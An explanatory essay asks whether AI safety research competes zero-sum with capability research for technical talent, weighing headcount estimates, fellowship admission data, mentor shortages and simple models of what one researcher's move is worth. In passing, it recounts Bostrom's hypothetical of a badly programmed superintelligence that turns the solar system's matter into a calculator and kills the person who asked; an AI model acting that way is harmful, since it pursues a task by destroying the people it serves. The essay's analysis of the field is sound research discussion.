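# Is AI safety research in a zero-sum competition with capability research for technical talent?

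## What does it mean to say that safety and capability research compete for the same people?

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) falls roughly into two kinds. Capability research aims to make AI systems do more, or do it better or more cheaply. Examples include a training method that raises a model's scores in mathematics and one that achieves the same scores with fewer chips. Safety research is technical work meant to reduce the chance that AI systems cause serious harm. Its best-known branch, alignment research, tries to make systems pursue the goals that people intend for them. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ people to do both kinds of research, which require much the same training in mathematics, programming and running large experiments.

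Some people who fear that AI could destroy humanity argue that safety and capability research are in a zero-sum competition for talent, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. They reason that skilled researchers are scarce, so each one who works on safety is one fewer making AI more powerful. Opponents answer that the number of researchers grows, that employers replace those who leave, and that each kind of research uses findings from the other.

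The definitions above classify work by its purpose, which can mislead. *Safetywashing* (2024), a paper on whether safety benchmarks measure safety, lists several ways work gets mislabeled as safety research. People tend to treat whatever a safety team publishes as safety work. Companies present capability gains as safety progress to improve their image, and grant applicants have reason to do the same. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) offers a stricter test: whether a method improves the ratio of safety to general capabilities. A method that raises both in proportion leaves that ratio unchanged, even if a safety team developed it.

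Concern about existential risk sets the two kinds of research against each other. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined this as a risk whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or drastically and permanently reduce its potential. One of his examples was a badly programmed superintelligence, a machine far beyond any human intellect. Asked to solve a mathematical problem, it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has since signed a public statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and war, according to Fox Business' *Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng argues AI poses no 'meaningful risk'*. For someone who takes the danger seriously, safety research has to find its answers before capability research produces the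 system that needs them.

High pay is one sign that technical talent is in short supply. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Ng told senators that AI engineers' salaries are high and that public agencies would need more money to attract staff able to study AI's risks. *Reshaping the AI Industry*, a May 2022 essay on how to turn the field towards safety, claims that the top researchers are orders of magnitude more productive than the median one, though it gives no data. If that is even roughly right, the shortage is of a small number of particular people, and a larger supply of programmers would do little to relieve it. Safety research has also had few of the experienced mentors that newcomers need.

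### From technologies to careers

The idea behind the talent argument predates today's AI industry. Bostrom argued in 2002 that nobody can reliably stop a technology with large commercial potential. Bans get violated, and for some technologies a single violation would be fatal. But people can influence how fast different technologies arrive and in what order. He therefore proposed differential technological development, the strategy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. In biology, that would mean developing vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors quickly while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

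Fewer people remember that Bostrom put superintelligence on the list of technologies to speed up. He granted that it had its own dangers, but argued that humanity would have to face them eventually and that an early superintelligence could help with other risks, above all nanotechnology. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, finds the passage remarkable because he suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as protective. He wonders how much the classification depends on what people are worried about at the time. His other examples are also hard to classify. A missile shield, for instance, protects the country that has it but may also make that country readier to strike first. Nielsen concludes that anyone who relies on the category of protective technology should have diverse, independent judges re-examine it regularly. The same caution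 applies to careers, because whether a researcher's move counts as a gain depends on how her old and new work are classified.

Bostrom wrote about technologies, and applying his argument to jobs requires the further premise that how fast a technology develops depends on who works on it. By the spring of 2022, several people worried about AI had added that premise. *Reshaping the AI Industry* puts it most plainly, saying that when persuasion succeeds in directing an hour or a dollar to alignment research, that hour or dollar does not go into capabilities.

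That essay puts the ratio of safety research to all other AI research at 1 to 49, which it treats as a rough estimate. At that ratio, one researcher in fifty works on safety. If each of the other 49 gave 2% of their working time to safety, the hours spent on it would nearly double, and all other AI research would lose 2% of its hours. Whether doubling the hours would double the progress depends on the marginal return, which is the extra progress from adding one more researcher. The essay concedes that this return might be fairly small in a field that has yet to settle on its methods.

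The most ambitious plan of that spring was to recruit every capability researcher into safety and keep them there until someone solved the alignment problem. Its supporters would talk to researchers one at a time and train newcomers who would then train others. They also hoped to make capability research less prestigious, so that people would see a job in it as they see a job with an oil company, well paid but not much admired. They aimed for a near-monopoly on AI talent worldwide.

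The oil company was part of a longer comparison between capability research and burning fossil fuels. On this view, each company and country gains by pressing ahead, the danger falls on everyone, and competition between firms and between the United States and China keeps them all from stopping. Safety research is like green energy, which society should expand as fast as it can. The comparison fits the incentives better than it fits the technology. Solar power replaces coal, so progress in solar power cuts the demand for coal. Safety techniques don't replace capable models in this way, because developers apply the techniques to those models, and customers may want the models more as a result.

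Recruiting capability researchers into safety looked attractive because each person who switches adds one to safety and takes one from capability, narrowing the gap in headcount by two. A physicist who takes up alignment without having worked on AI before narrows it by only one.

The subtraction matters so much because a delay gives more time to everybody already working on safety. Suppose that a researcher does *x* units of alignment work a year and that *n* years remain before AI transforms the world. Working directly, she contributes *xn*. If she instead delays that moment by *m* years, and *p* people do alignment work at her rate, the delay adds *xmp*. Delay is therefore the better use of her time whenever *mp* exceeds *n*. For example, with ten years left and 300 people at work, a delay of about twelve days would match everything she could do in the decade. The calculation doesn't show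 whether one person can cause a delay that long, and critics of the recruitment plan thought one person could not. They replied that if returns to research are logarithmic, almost all the benefit of a move comes from the addition to safety, and that the campaign itself might backfire.

Taken alone, the subtraction oddly implies that paying a capability researcher to do nothing would count as a contribution to safety. *Convincing All Capability Researchers*, a post from about the same time, comes fairly close to this. It proposed paying the thousand most respected AI researchers $1 million each to work on alignment for three months, with another $100 million for a solution that alignment researchers could not refute. The aim was for their expected failure to persuade them and their colleagues that the problem is hard. Commenters objected that employers would fight the scheme, because losing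 their staff for three months would wreck their business plans. One suggested spreading the leave over two years, with an eighth of the researchers away at any time.

People who think the extinction risk is negligible also complain about lost talent. Ng told the senators that some students stay out of AI because they do not want to contribute to human extinction. In a letter to readers, The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, he attributed this claim to high-school students on courses designed by Kira Learning, a company that his AI Fund backs. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, warned that such talk could leave the United States short of software engineers, though he did not separate warnings of extinction from predictions of mass job losses (Ma, 2026, *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'*). Yann LeCun, Meta's former AI chief, called extinction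 fears "extremely destructive" for teenagers, but he was more concerned about their mental health than their careers (Axios, 2026, *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*). This evidence is anecdotal, comes from people with a stake in AI's growth, and includes no count of the students who turned away. The complaint also differs from competition between the two fields, because a student who gives up on AI altogether is lost to capability research without joining safety research.

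### Four premises

For the talent argument to work in its full form, four things have to be true:

1. The pool of people able to do the research is fixed.
2. When someone leaves capability research, nobody takes their place.
3. Neither kind of work advances the other.
4. Slower progress in capabilities lowers the risk.

If the pool of technical talent is fixed, safety research can grow only by drawing people away from capability research. Testing this requires headcounts, preferably in full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is one person working full time, since some researchers divide their week. A growing pool would weaken the argument but not refute it, because the number of trained people is nearly fixed in any given month and a new graduate who could do either job still has to choose.

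The replacement rate is the share of a departing researcher's contribution that the employer recovers by hiring or reassigning someone else. The talent argument holds only if this rate is near zero. A commenter on *Convincing All Capability Researchers* put the number of "replacement-level" AI researchers at well over 10,000, which suggests a high rate for ordinary staff. If *Reshaping the AI Industry* is right about the few researchers whose output is many times the median, the rate for them would be much lower. A recruiter who believes the argument should therefore care more about who moves than about how many people do.

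The claim that neither kind of research advances the other rules out spillover, where work done for one also produces progress in the other. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly, is a likely counterexample because it can make a model both better behaved and more useful. An alignment tax is the performance, time or money given up to make a system safer. The tax is negative when the safer system also performs better, which gives even a company that cares only about performance a reason to pay for the safety work.

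The 2022 essay *Reshaping the AI Industry* puts the talent argument most plainly, but it does not treat safety and capability research as separate. It describes them as "very much positively correlated", because a model that goes wrong in unfamiliar conditions is both badly aligned and bad at its job. One reader of the essay went further and expected any group able to solve the hard parts of alignment to be far ahead of the mainstream in capabilities as well.

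Replacement and spillover together determine how one researcher's move from capabilities to safety changes capability progress. Let *r* be the replacement rate, and let *k* be the capability progress that a year of safety work produces as a by-product, as a fraction of what the same person would have achieved in a year of capability work. The move then changes capability progress by −(1 − *r*) + *k*. If *r* and *k* are both zero, the change is −1, the full subtraction that the recruitment plan counted on. If *r* is 0.7 and *k* is 0.4 (invented figures), the change is +0.1, so the move slightly speeds capabilities up. The essay considers it doubtful that an hour of alignment work could advance capabilities more than an hour aimed straight at them. This implies that *k* is less than 1, which guarantees that the move slows capabilities only if employers leave the vacancy open.

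Slower capability progress lowers risk only if something useful happens in the time it frees. Some research needs serial time, because its steps must follow one another however many people work on it, and a delay provides that time. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), an economic model of how an AI company divides its computing power, finds that where much safety progress happens without dedicated computing power, slowing capability research gives that progress longer to accumulate, while extra computing power for safety adds relatively little. Bostrom's case for an early superintelligence supports the opposite conclusion, since a delay also prolongs exposure to dangers that a superintelligence might help with. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* takes a position between the two. It argues that greater capabilities have mixed effects on safety, and therefore denies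 that safety research is at odds with capability research.

### Sharing a resource and wanting opposite things

The talent argument tends to conflate two claims. The first is that researchers' time is a rival input, meaning that it cannot be put to two uses at once. This is true, and hardly anyone disputes it. A researcher who spends an hour improving a model's coding cannot use that same hour to test the model for deception, although some projects produce results that serve both purposes. The second claim is that safety and capability research are in a zero-sum game, in which whatever is better for one side is worse for the other by the same amount. This doesn't follow from the rivalry over time, because whether a game is zero-sum depends on what the players want.

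Two people are enough to show the difference. Ada leads a capability team and Ben a safety team at the same company, and they share one researcher who works forty hours a week. Every hour that Ada gets is an hour that Ben does not. Suppose first that each of them cares only about the hours their own team receives. Their scores then always add up to forty, and any gain for Ada is an equal loss for Ben. (Subtract twenty from each score and the total is zero.)

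Now suppose that both want the company to release a system that works and does no damage, which takes both kinds of research, but each still somewhat favors their own team. Each person's score for a split could then be the capability hours multiplied by the safety hours, plus ten points for every hour their own team receives.

| Hours on capabilities / safety | Ada, own hours only | Ben, own hours only | Ada, shared aim | Ben, shared aim |
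|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 / 0 | 40 | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| 30 / 10 | 30 | 10 | 600 | 400 |
| 25 / 15 | 25 | 15 | 625 | 525 |
| 20 / 20 | 20 | 20 | 600 | 600 |
| 15 / 25 | 15 | 25 | 525 | 625 |
| 10 / 30 | 10 | 30 | 400 | 600 |
| 0 / 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 400 |

An hour the researcher spends on safety is still an hour not spent on capabilities, yet Ada and Ben now agree about most of the range. If all forty hours start on capabilities, each of the first fifteen moved to safety makes both of them better off. They disagree about the next ten, which Ben wants moved and Ada does not. Beyond twenty-five hours, both think safety has too much. If safety starts with a very small share, as the ratio of one to 49 would suggest, the first hours moved benefit both.

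The example leaves out anyone else who might want the researcher and any other source of researchers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* describes three uses for a company's computing power: safety research, capability research and serving customers. Safety research can therefore get more computing power from the customers' share without reducing capability research's share. Similarly, safety researchers can come from outside capability research, for instance from product engineering or a university physics department.

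Which half of the table is closer to real life depends partly on what capability researchers believe about the risk. *Reshaping the AI Industry* calls the AI research community an almost optimal engine of apocalypse, yet it also says that the overwhelming majority of its members do not want to end the world. Capability researchers would die in a catastrophe along with everybody else. But the shared aim matters in the example only because Ada believes that the safety hours accomplish something. Ng, in a calculation he called hypothetical, put the chance of AI taking over and causing human extinction within a century at one in ten million. Someone with that estimate would see little value in safety hours spent on preventing extinction, and would count each transfer of staff as a plain loss, much as Ada does in the left half of the table. A good part of the apparent conflict of interests between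 the two camps may therefore be a disagreement about how large the risk is.

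## How many people work on each, and can the pool grow?

The talent argument's first premise, that the pool of able researchers is fixed, is partly a question of counting. AI companies don't say how many of their staff work on safety, and nobody keeps a register of AI researchers, so every count is an outsider's rough estimate. Safety research is much the smaller field in these estimates, but plausible ratios range from about five capability researchers per safety researcher to more than four hundred.

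### The safety field

The most detailed count, from September 2025, is about 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety research and about 500 in non-technical work (policy, governance and advocacy). The person who made that count estimated 300 and 100 for 2022.

The technical list has about 70 organizations. Its compiler found them through web searches, partly with an AI research tool. The compiler then looked at each organization's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications and guessed intuitively how many people there did safety work. The largest estimate is 50 people, for the UK government's AI Security Institute. The estimates are 40 for Anthropic, 30 for Google DeepMind and 15 for OpenAI.

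Readers pointed out, and the compiler agreed, that this count covers only people at organizations known for safety. It leaves out academics who do the same research under another name, people who work on safety part-time, and many Chinese groups. It lists 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, but a staff member put the number closer to 18. Other errors inflate the count. The non-technical list includes 25 people at a Cambridge center, though one of the center's researchers thought perhaps a quarter of them worked on the relevant risks. Another reader noticed that each revision had raised the figures for past years, and inferred that the true current total was 50 to 100% higher, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical researchers.

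The growth rate is less certain than the total. A curve fitted to the technical data rises by 21% a year, but the method assumes every organization has had its present staff since the year it was founded. It therefore counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, which overstates the early totals and understates the growth. The technical count rose from 300 in 2022 to 600 in 2025, which implies 26% a year, although part of that rise comes from a more thorough search. The search accounts for even more of the non-technical rise from 100 to 500, since many of the organizations on the new list already existed in 2022. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* gives about 100 full-time researchers on catastrophic AI risk in 2018 and six times as many by 2025, which works out to 29% a year.

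There seems to be no later count of the whole field, and people who follow its hiring were still asking for one in the spring of 2026. If growth has continued at 21 to 29%, the technical field now has about 730 to 770 people by the 2025 definition.

More recently, Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, estimated that 373 people worked full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4% of the companies' combined staff of more than 11,000. Olson (2026) published the estimate in March in a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to the full column, which Mint reprinted, Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles because the companies had declined to give figures. It counted safety staff broadly, including people who keep systems secure, people who try to stop chatbots from driving users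 into psychosis, fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimate too low but again declined to supply a better one. xAI did not reply. Anthropic said that it builds safety work into all its key teams and that the figure of 119 for its own safety staff "materially understates" the real number. This is a reasonable objection to counting by job title, because the same engineer may train a model to refuse requests for help with weapons one day and to write better code the next. But the companies could have published their own counts from their payrolls, using whatever definition they preferred.

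The 2025 count gave Anthropic 40 safety researchers, a third of the Glass.ai figure from six months later. The gap is much more likely to come from different definitions than from hiring. The earlier count covered teams working full time on technical safety research, while Glass.ai counted anyone whose job was to make the product safe.

### The capability field

Estimates of the number of capability researchers are even rougher. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes there are 50,000 AI researchers worldwide. It starts from a reported total of about 20,000 different authors on machine-learning papers in 2019 and rounds up generously to allow for growth. Its range for spending on this research runs from one-fifth of the central value to five times that value, which would imply 10,000 to 250,000 researchers if headcount accounted for all of the uncertainty. A figure of more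 than 100,000 was also circulating in 2022.

Lists of authors don't reliably show who advances the most powerful models. They include a doctoral student who once used a neural network to identify crop diseases but omit a company engineer who never publishes. They probably omit more such engineers now, because around 2022 AI companies began to restrict what their staff could publish, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes.

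Nobody has published a count of the people who advance frontier models. The four companies' 11,000 employees include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, so the number of capability researchers there must be well below that. Meta and the Chinese developers would add more. The number of people behind any one advance could be very small. According to Mint, about a dozen of Google DeepMind's roughly 4,000 employees formed the core team behind its Nobel-winning work on protein folding.

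The table shows how much the ratio changes with the definition. The figure of 2,000 frontier researchers is invented, only to illustrate the effect of a narrow definition. The 85 safety researchers are those the 2025 count assigned to Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

| Who counts as capability | Number | Who counts as safety | Number | Capability per safety person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI researchers, top of the range implied by *GATE* | 250,000 | Technical field, 2025 | 600 | 417 |
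| All AI researchers, central figure in *GATE* | 50,000 | Technical field, 2025 | 600 | 83 |
| All other staff at four companies | 10,600 | Glass.ai's wide count | 373 | 28 |
| Frontier researchers (invented) | 2,000 | Research teams at three companies | 85 | 24 |
| Frontier researchers (invented) | 2,000 | Glass.ai's wide count | 373 | 5 |

The essay *Reshaping the AI Industry* used a ratio of 49 to 1 in 2022, which falls in the middle. The bottom row makes the companies look better because it uses a strict definition of capability research but a loose one of safety work. With strict definitions of both, the ratio goes back up to 24 to 1.

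The talent argument has force only if safety recruits come from the small group of researchers at the frontier, or would otherwise have joined it. Doubling the technical safety field would take 600 recruits. If all of them came from AI research at large, capability research would lose 1.2% of its people, but if they came from a group of 2,000 frontier researchers, that group would lose 30%.

Capability research has also been growing, probably faster than safety. OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and about 3,000 in 2025. The number of machine-learning papers published each year has roughly doubled every two years, or grown by 41% a year. Neither figure measures capability researchers directly, but a reader of the 2025 safety count used them to guess that the capability field was growing by 30 to 40% a year. Both fields have expanded several times over, which they couldn't have done by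 dividing a fixed pool of talent, so the pool is not fixed over periods as long as a decade.

### The queue to get in

People are trying to enter safety research. The best data come from MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for about three months. Applications rose roughly twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, and admission became nearly as competitive as Harvard's.

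The MATS fellowship received 2,203 applications for summer 2026 and made 126 offers, or 5.7%, according to its *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*. Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, had earlier put the rate at about 15%. The rate fell because applications grew faster than places, even though the summer 2026 intake was the largest in the programme's history, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*.

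MATS selected applicants in three stages. A language model screened out people who clearly fell short, leaving 1,991. A scoring formula then cut these to 804, who could apply to particular mentors. The mentors ranked 189 of them, of whom 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list. In the end, 108 people accepted, according to MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*.

These numbers seem to reflect both applicants who aren't good enough and a shortage of places. The mentors declined to rank most of the people they considered. But MATS had cut the pool from 1,991 to 804 to keep the mentors' reading manageable, and a third of the people they did rank got no offer. Kidd wrote that many applicants rejected in the earlier, easier rounds were very proficient researchers or engineers, some of whom had already done safety research. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a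 2026 post that draws on rejection letters from some twenty organizations, calls such people near misses, meaning that they would have been a good fit had there been space.

Adding up rejections across programmes would overstate the reserve of talent, since the same people apply to several. An April 2026 review of the field's hiring also found that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for. It forecast that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships during the year, more than three times the 2025 count of the whole technical field. Some will do more than one fellowship and others will go back to a degree, but the field still has no prospect of employing them all at once.

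Some newcomers come from other fields, as Kidd did after a doctorate in physics. MATS says that it welcomes technical researchers with no experience of machine learning if they can show strong reasoning and research potential. Strong applicants from other fields can get in, but the scoring formula puts them at a disadvantage. On the track for experimental work, research skills make up half the score, and MATS multiplies that half by 0.6 if an applicant's experience is distant from the mentors' subjects. A physicist with a perfect research record could therefore lose 20 points out of 100. Technical skill makes up another 35% of the score, of which half is for machine-learning engineering, 30% for software engineering and 20% for mathematics.

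Other routes have opened for people at different career stages. Cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory for applicants from outside the usual channels, says that most of its programmes require neither a doctorate nor machine learning publications. Its recent additions include a paid residency at Anthropic for established technical leaders and a fellowship for senior security professionals. OpenAI (2026) has started a safety fellowship for outside researchers and engineers, running from September 2026 to February 2027.

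### Too few mentors

The next obstacle for people who finish a fellowship is finding a job with someone to supervise them. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders and heard repeatedly that safety organizations lack senior researchers. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers, so an organization with money to spend may still be unable to expand. Many have responded by hiring only people who need almost no supervision, which deepens the shortage because juniors who never get a first job do not become mentors. In an interview with Kidd around the start of 2026, the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution* also noted that many organizations are hiring, yet the field remains hard to enter. The MATS interviews offer only impressions. MATS also raises money to train researchers, so it has some interest in finding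 a training gap, but its account fits the application figures.

MATS has about 100 mentors for 108 fellows, so training more people this way would require many more mentors, however many people apply. Kidd explains that training a researcher takes a long time, that many drop out, and that much of the knowledge passes from person to person because nobody has managed to write it down.

MATS also found a few large organizations that could have supervised more people but had filled all the posts management allowed. An executive could have enlarged those teams simply by approving more posts.

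### What more money buys

Economists use the elasticity of labor supply to measure how much a pool of workers can expand. It is the percentage by which the amount of labor on offer rises when pay rises by 1%. If the elasticity is zero, the pool is fixed, and raising pay only means paying the same people more. If it is 1, raising pay by 10% brings in about 10% more labor.

An employer who spends more on research therefore gets some additional work and pays more for the work already being done. If the elasticity is *e*, the share of a small increase in the wage bill that buys additional labor is *e*/(1 + *e*), and the rest goes into higher pay. That share is half when the elasticity is 1 and a third when it is 0.5. *GATE* uses 0.35 for this share, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.54. On that assumption, doubling the money spent on researchers buys about 27% more research labor.

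The classic evidence on the problem comes from government research in the United States. Goolsbee's *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) compared the wages of scientists and engineers with federal research and development spending, using data from 1968 to 1994, according to the column *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*. Most research spending goes to salaries, and the supply of scientists and engineers was quite inelastic, so a significant part of each increase in federal spending went into higher wages. Physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work was close to defense, gained most. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what such spending achieves might be 30 to 50% too high. If so, a budget increase that seemed to buy $100 of extra research would have bought only $67 to $77.

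He also found that federal money raised scientists' wages at firms that received none of it, so those firms could afford less research. Similarly, when AI companies bid up researchers' salaries, universities and charities must pay more for the same people or lose them. The average doctoral stipend in computer science is already only about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, according to Transformer. Safety budgets are too small to raise AI researchers' salaries much overall, but they could easily raise the salaries of the few dozen people who can lead a safety team.

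The 30 to 50% figure does not carry over to AI research. A government program for fighter aircraft needed aeronautical engineers, who were in limited supply, whereas AI research can recruit from physics, mathematics and the far larger software industry. Salaries are also likely to be a smaller share of AI research costs, since training one frontier model takes hundreds of millions of dollars of computing power. The elasticity of supply is of little use for understanding junior safety jobs, because capable people are already waiting for them at current pay. Higher salaries would attract more applicants but would not add mentors.

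In *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, Romer (2001) similarly argued that the US government had subsidized companies' demand for scientists without checking whether universities would train more of them, and that the way universities were organized held the numbers down. In AI safety, the supply of new researchers depends on mentors in the same way. A donor who pays for ten more research posts may mostly push up salaries, while one who pays experienced researchers to take on students increases the number of people who can fill such posts later.

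### This year and ten years from now

Over a year or so, the number of senior safety researchers hardly changes, and spending more mostly moves them between employers. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, to oversee its work on the dangers of its own systems, at a base salary of up to $555,000. *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic* (Tang, 2026) reports that by February the company had hired Dylan Scandinaro from a safety team at Anthropic. Andrea Vallone, a senior safety researcher at OpenAI, had gone in the other direction. She joined Anthropic's alignment team under Jan Leike, himself a former head of safety research at OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. Two moves prove nothing about the whole market, but in each case one company's safety team gained the person the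 other's lost.

Safety teams sometimes compete directly with other engineering teams for staff. The hiring managers who spoke to MATS distinguished research on new safety methods from building those methods into a product without making it worse at anything else. Companies rely heavily on their existing engineers for the second kind of work, because they know the systems and have years of experience. Someone just out of a fellowship can rarely do it. Moving one of these engineers to safety takes her away from whatever she was building, as the talent argument describes.

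Over time, junior researchers become senior enough to mentor others. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a field has 100 mentors, each trains one person a year, and half of the trainees become mentors four years later. The number of mentors stays at 100 for the first four years, however much money donors offer. After that, 50 new mentors join each year, bringing the total to 300 by the start of the eighth year. A survey in the third year would find a fixed pool and miss this later growth.

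The field may not have eight years. Kidd said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that 2033 was a reasonable central guess for AI with roughly human-level general abilities, with about a 20% chance of it arriving by 2028. If it comes in 2033, somebody who began a fellowship this summer could be training others well before then. But if it comes in 2028, nearly all the senior people who will ever work on the problem are already in the field or a neighboring one, so the pool of senior people is close to fixed.

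## What changes when one researcher moves from capabilities to safety?

A critic of the 2022 plan to recruit every capability researcher objected to counting each move twice, once as a gain for safety and once as a loss for capabilities. The critic saw some reasons to expect logarithmic returns from both kinds of research, meaning that each doubling of effort produces the same amount of progress. Going from 300 safety researchers to 600 would then achieve as much as going from 600 to 1,200. Adding or removing one person would therefore matter less in a large field than in a small one. Because capability research is much larger than safety research, nearly all the benefit of a move would come from the person's work in safety.

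If that is right, recruiters should look for whoever would do the most good safety research, and it hardly matters whether those people now work on capabilities. The critic also saw no need for safety researchers to outnumber capability researchers. The number of people needed to solve the alignment problem in time could be twice the number working on capabilities or a millionth of it.

### The value of one move

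Suppose that *S* people work on safety and *C* people on capabilities, and that progress in each field rises with the natural logarithm of its headcount. The slope of the logarithm at *S* is 1/*S*, so one more safety researcher adds about 1/*S* to progress in safety. At a replacement rate of *r*, capability research loses 1 − *r* of a person, which lowers its progress by about (1 − *r*)/*C*. If a unit of progress gained in safety is worth as much as a unit of progress avoided in capabilities, the value of the move is

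1/*S* + (1 − *r*)/*C*

The first term is the extra safety work and the second is the slowdown in capabilities. In the table, *S* is 600, from the 2025 count of technical safety researchers. The values of *C* and *r* are illustrative, since nobody has measured either.

| Capability researchers (*C*) | Replacement rate (*r*) | Value of the safety work | Value of the slowdown | Slowdown's share of the total |
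|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.00167 | 0.00010 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.00167 | 0.00100 | 38% |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.00167 | 0.00020 | 11% |

A recruiter might be choosing between a capability researcher and a physicist who would be equally good at safety research but has never worked on AI. Hiring the physicist provides only the first term. In the top row, the capability researcher is worth 6% more than the physicist, which would hardly justify any extra effort to persuade her. She is worth 60% more in the middle row and 12% more in the bottom row.

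In reply to the critic, a supporter of the recruitment plan disputed the size of *C*, estimating that a few companies and top universities make 80% of the progress and that fewer than 1,000 people are advancing general capabilities. That estimate favors the middle row if nobody replaces the people who leave. The critic agreed that such a small group would be easier to win over, but still doubted that many of its members would be persuaded. The critic took the estimate as a reason to weight researchers' hours by how much they advance general AI, not as evidence against logarithmic returns.

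The supporter's figure is compatible with the count of well over 10,000 "replacement-level" researchers in the comments on *Convincing All Capability Researchers*. A thousand people could be responsible for most of the progress while ten thousand others could do their jobs somewhat less well. This is the case in the bottom row, where the slowdown is back down to 11% of the value. A small *C* therefore gives the talent argument little support unless *r* is also small.

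### Buying time

The same slowdown can look far more valuable when measured in researchers' working time. A delay of *m* years gives *p* safety researchers *m* × *p* extra years in total, compared with the *n* years that one person could contribute directly. With 600 people in the field, a six-day delay adds about as much working time as one person would contribute in a decade.

A researcher who moves from capabilities to safety adds her own safety work and, by slowing capability research, gives other safety researchers more time. Suppose transformative AI requires a fixed amount of capability research, which *C* people would finish in *n* years. If one of them leaves, the rest need about *n*(1 − *r*)/*C* years longer, where *r* is the share of her work that a replacement does. With 1,000 capability researchers, ten years and no replacement, the delay is 3.65 days. That gives 600 safety researchers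 a combined 6 extra years of work. The mover herself does 10 years of safety work, so the delay accounts for 6/16, or 38%, of the total gain. With 10,000 capability researchers, the delay is about nine hours and accounts for 6%.

This calculation gives the same shares as the table without using logarithms. The total safety work done before the deadline is the number of safety researchers multiplied by the time left, and the time left is inversely proportional to the number of capability researchers. A 1% rise in *S* therefore increases that total by the same amount as a 1% fall in *C*. This partly justifies weighting the two terms equally, which otherwise looks arbitrary.

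The justification is incomplete because companies also make progress by buying more chips, so losing 1% of their researchers would probably slow them by less than 1%. If it slowed them by half a percent, the slowdown's share in the middle row would fall from 38% to 23%. On the other hand, a delay gives governments time to act, and it allows more time for research that must be done in sequence, which extra staff cannot speed up. Someone would have to weight the slowdown about 1.7 times as heavily as the safety work for it to make up half the value of a move in the middle row, 8 times in the bottom row and 17 times in the top row.

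In November 2022, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez used the comparison to argue that 40 to 60% of alignment researchers should work on buying time. They believed that only about 20% were doing so. Most of the work they proposed was persuasion, through holding conferences with AI companies, building tests that reveal dangerous behavior, and writing papers that demonstrate risks in real systems.

Readers of the essay *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (2022) disagreed about whether the size of the capability field matters. Linch estimated that about 300 people work on safety and 30,000 on capabilities, and concluded that buying time should be 100 times less efficient than direct research. Emrik replied that the 30,000 cancel out because they threaten the success of both strategies equally. An average member of a field of 300 does 0.3% of its work, so a year spent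 on buying time matches a year of direct research if it delays AI by 0.3% of a year, or a little over a day.

Emrik's point holds for the value of a delay, which depends only on how many safety researchers benefit. But Linch's factor of 100 is *C*/*S*, which determines how much delay one person can cause by leaving capability research. A third reader thought the people really advancing each field numbered more like 30 in safety and 3,000 in capabilities, which gives the same factor. The ratio matters much less if whole companies can be persuaded, since one agreement could slow thousands of researchers at once.

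Linch then argued that if safety researchers produced a cheap tool that made AI systems safe, the major companies would probably adopt it and perhaps even thank them. Asking the same companies to hold off runs against their interests, and the more people have a stake in AI, the more people there are to persuade. Capability researchers therefore have little reason to resist the first term in the formula but good reason to resist the second. The critic of the recruitment plan warned that an organized campaign to persuade researchers one by one might strike them as weird or even unethical, and turn them against the whole subject.

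Comparing *m* × *p* with *n* also treats every year as equally useful. Larsen and colleagues preferred delays that come at the end, when a company is about to release a dangerous system. By then the safety field would be larger, would know which kind of system it had to make safe, and might have AI assistants, which they thought could make a year of alignment research five to ten times as valuable as a year in 2022. They wrote that persuading capability researchers to switch provides extra time without the last two of these advantages, so even in their view individual moves produce one of the less valuable kinds of delay.

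The result also depends on how fast each field grows. One departure delays capabilities at the end of the period, so the value of that delay depends on how large each field is by then. If both fields grow at the same rate, the shares in the table stay the same. If safety grows by 21% a year and capabilities by 30% (rough guesses from the 2025 count and one of its readers), the ratio of safety to capability researchers halves within ten years, and the slowdown's share in the top row drops to about 3%.

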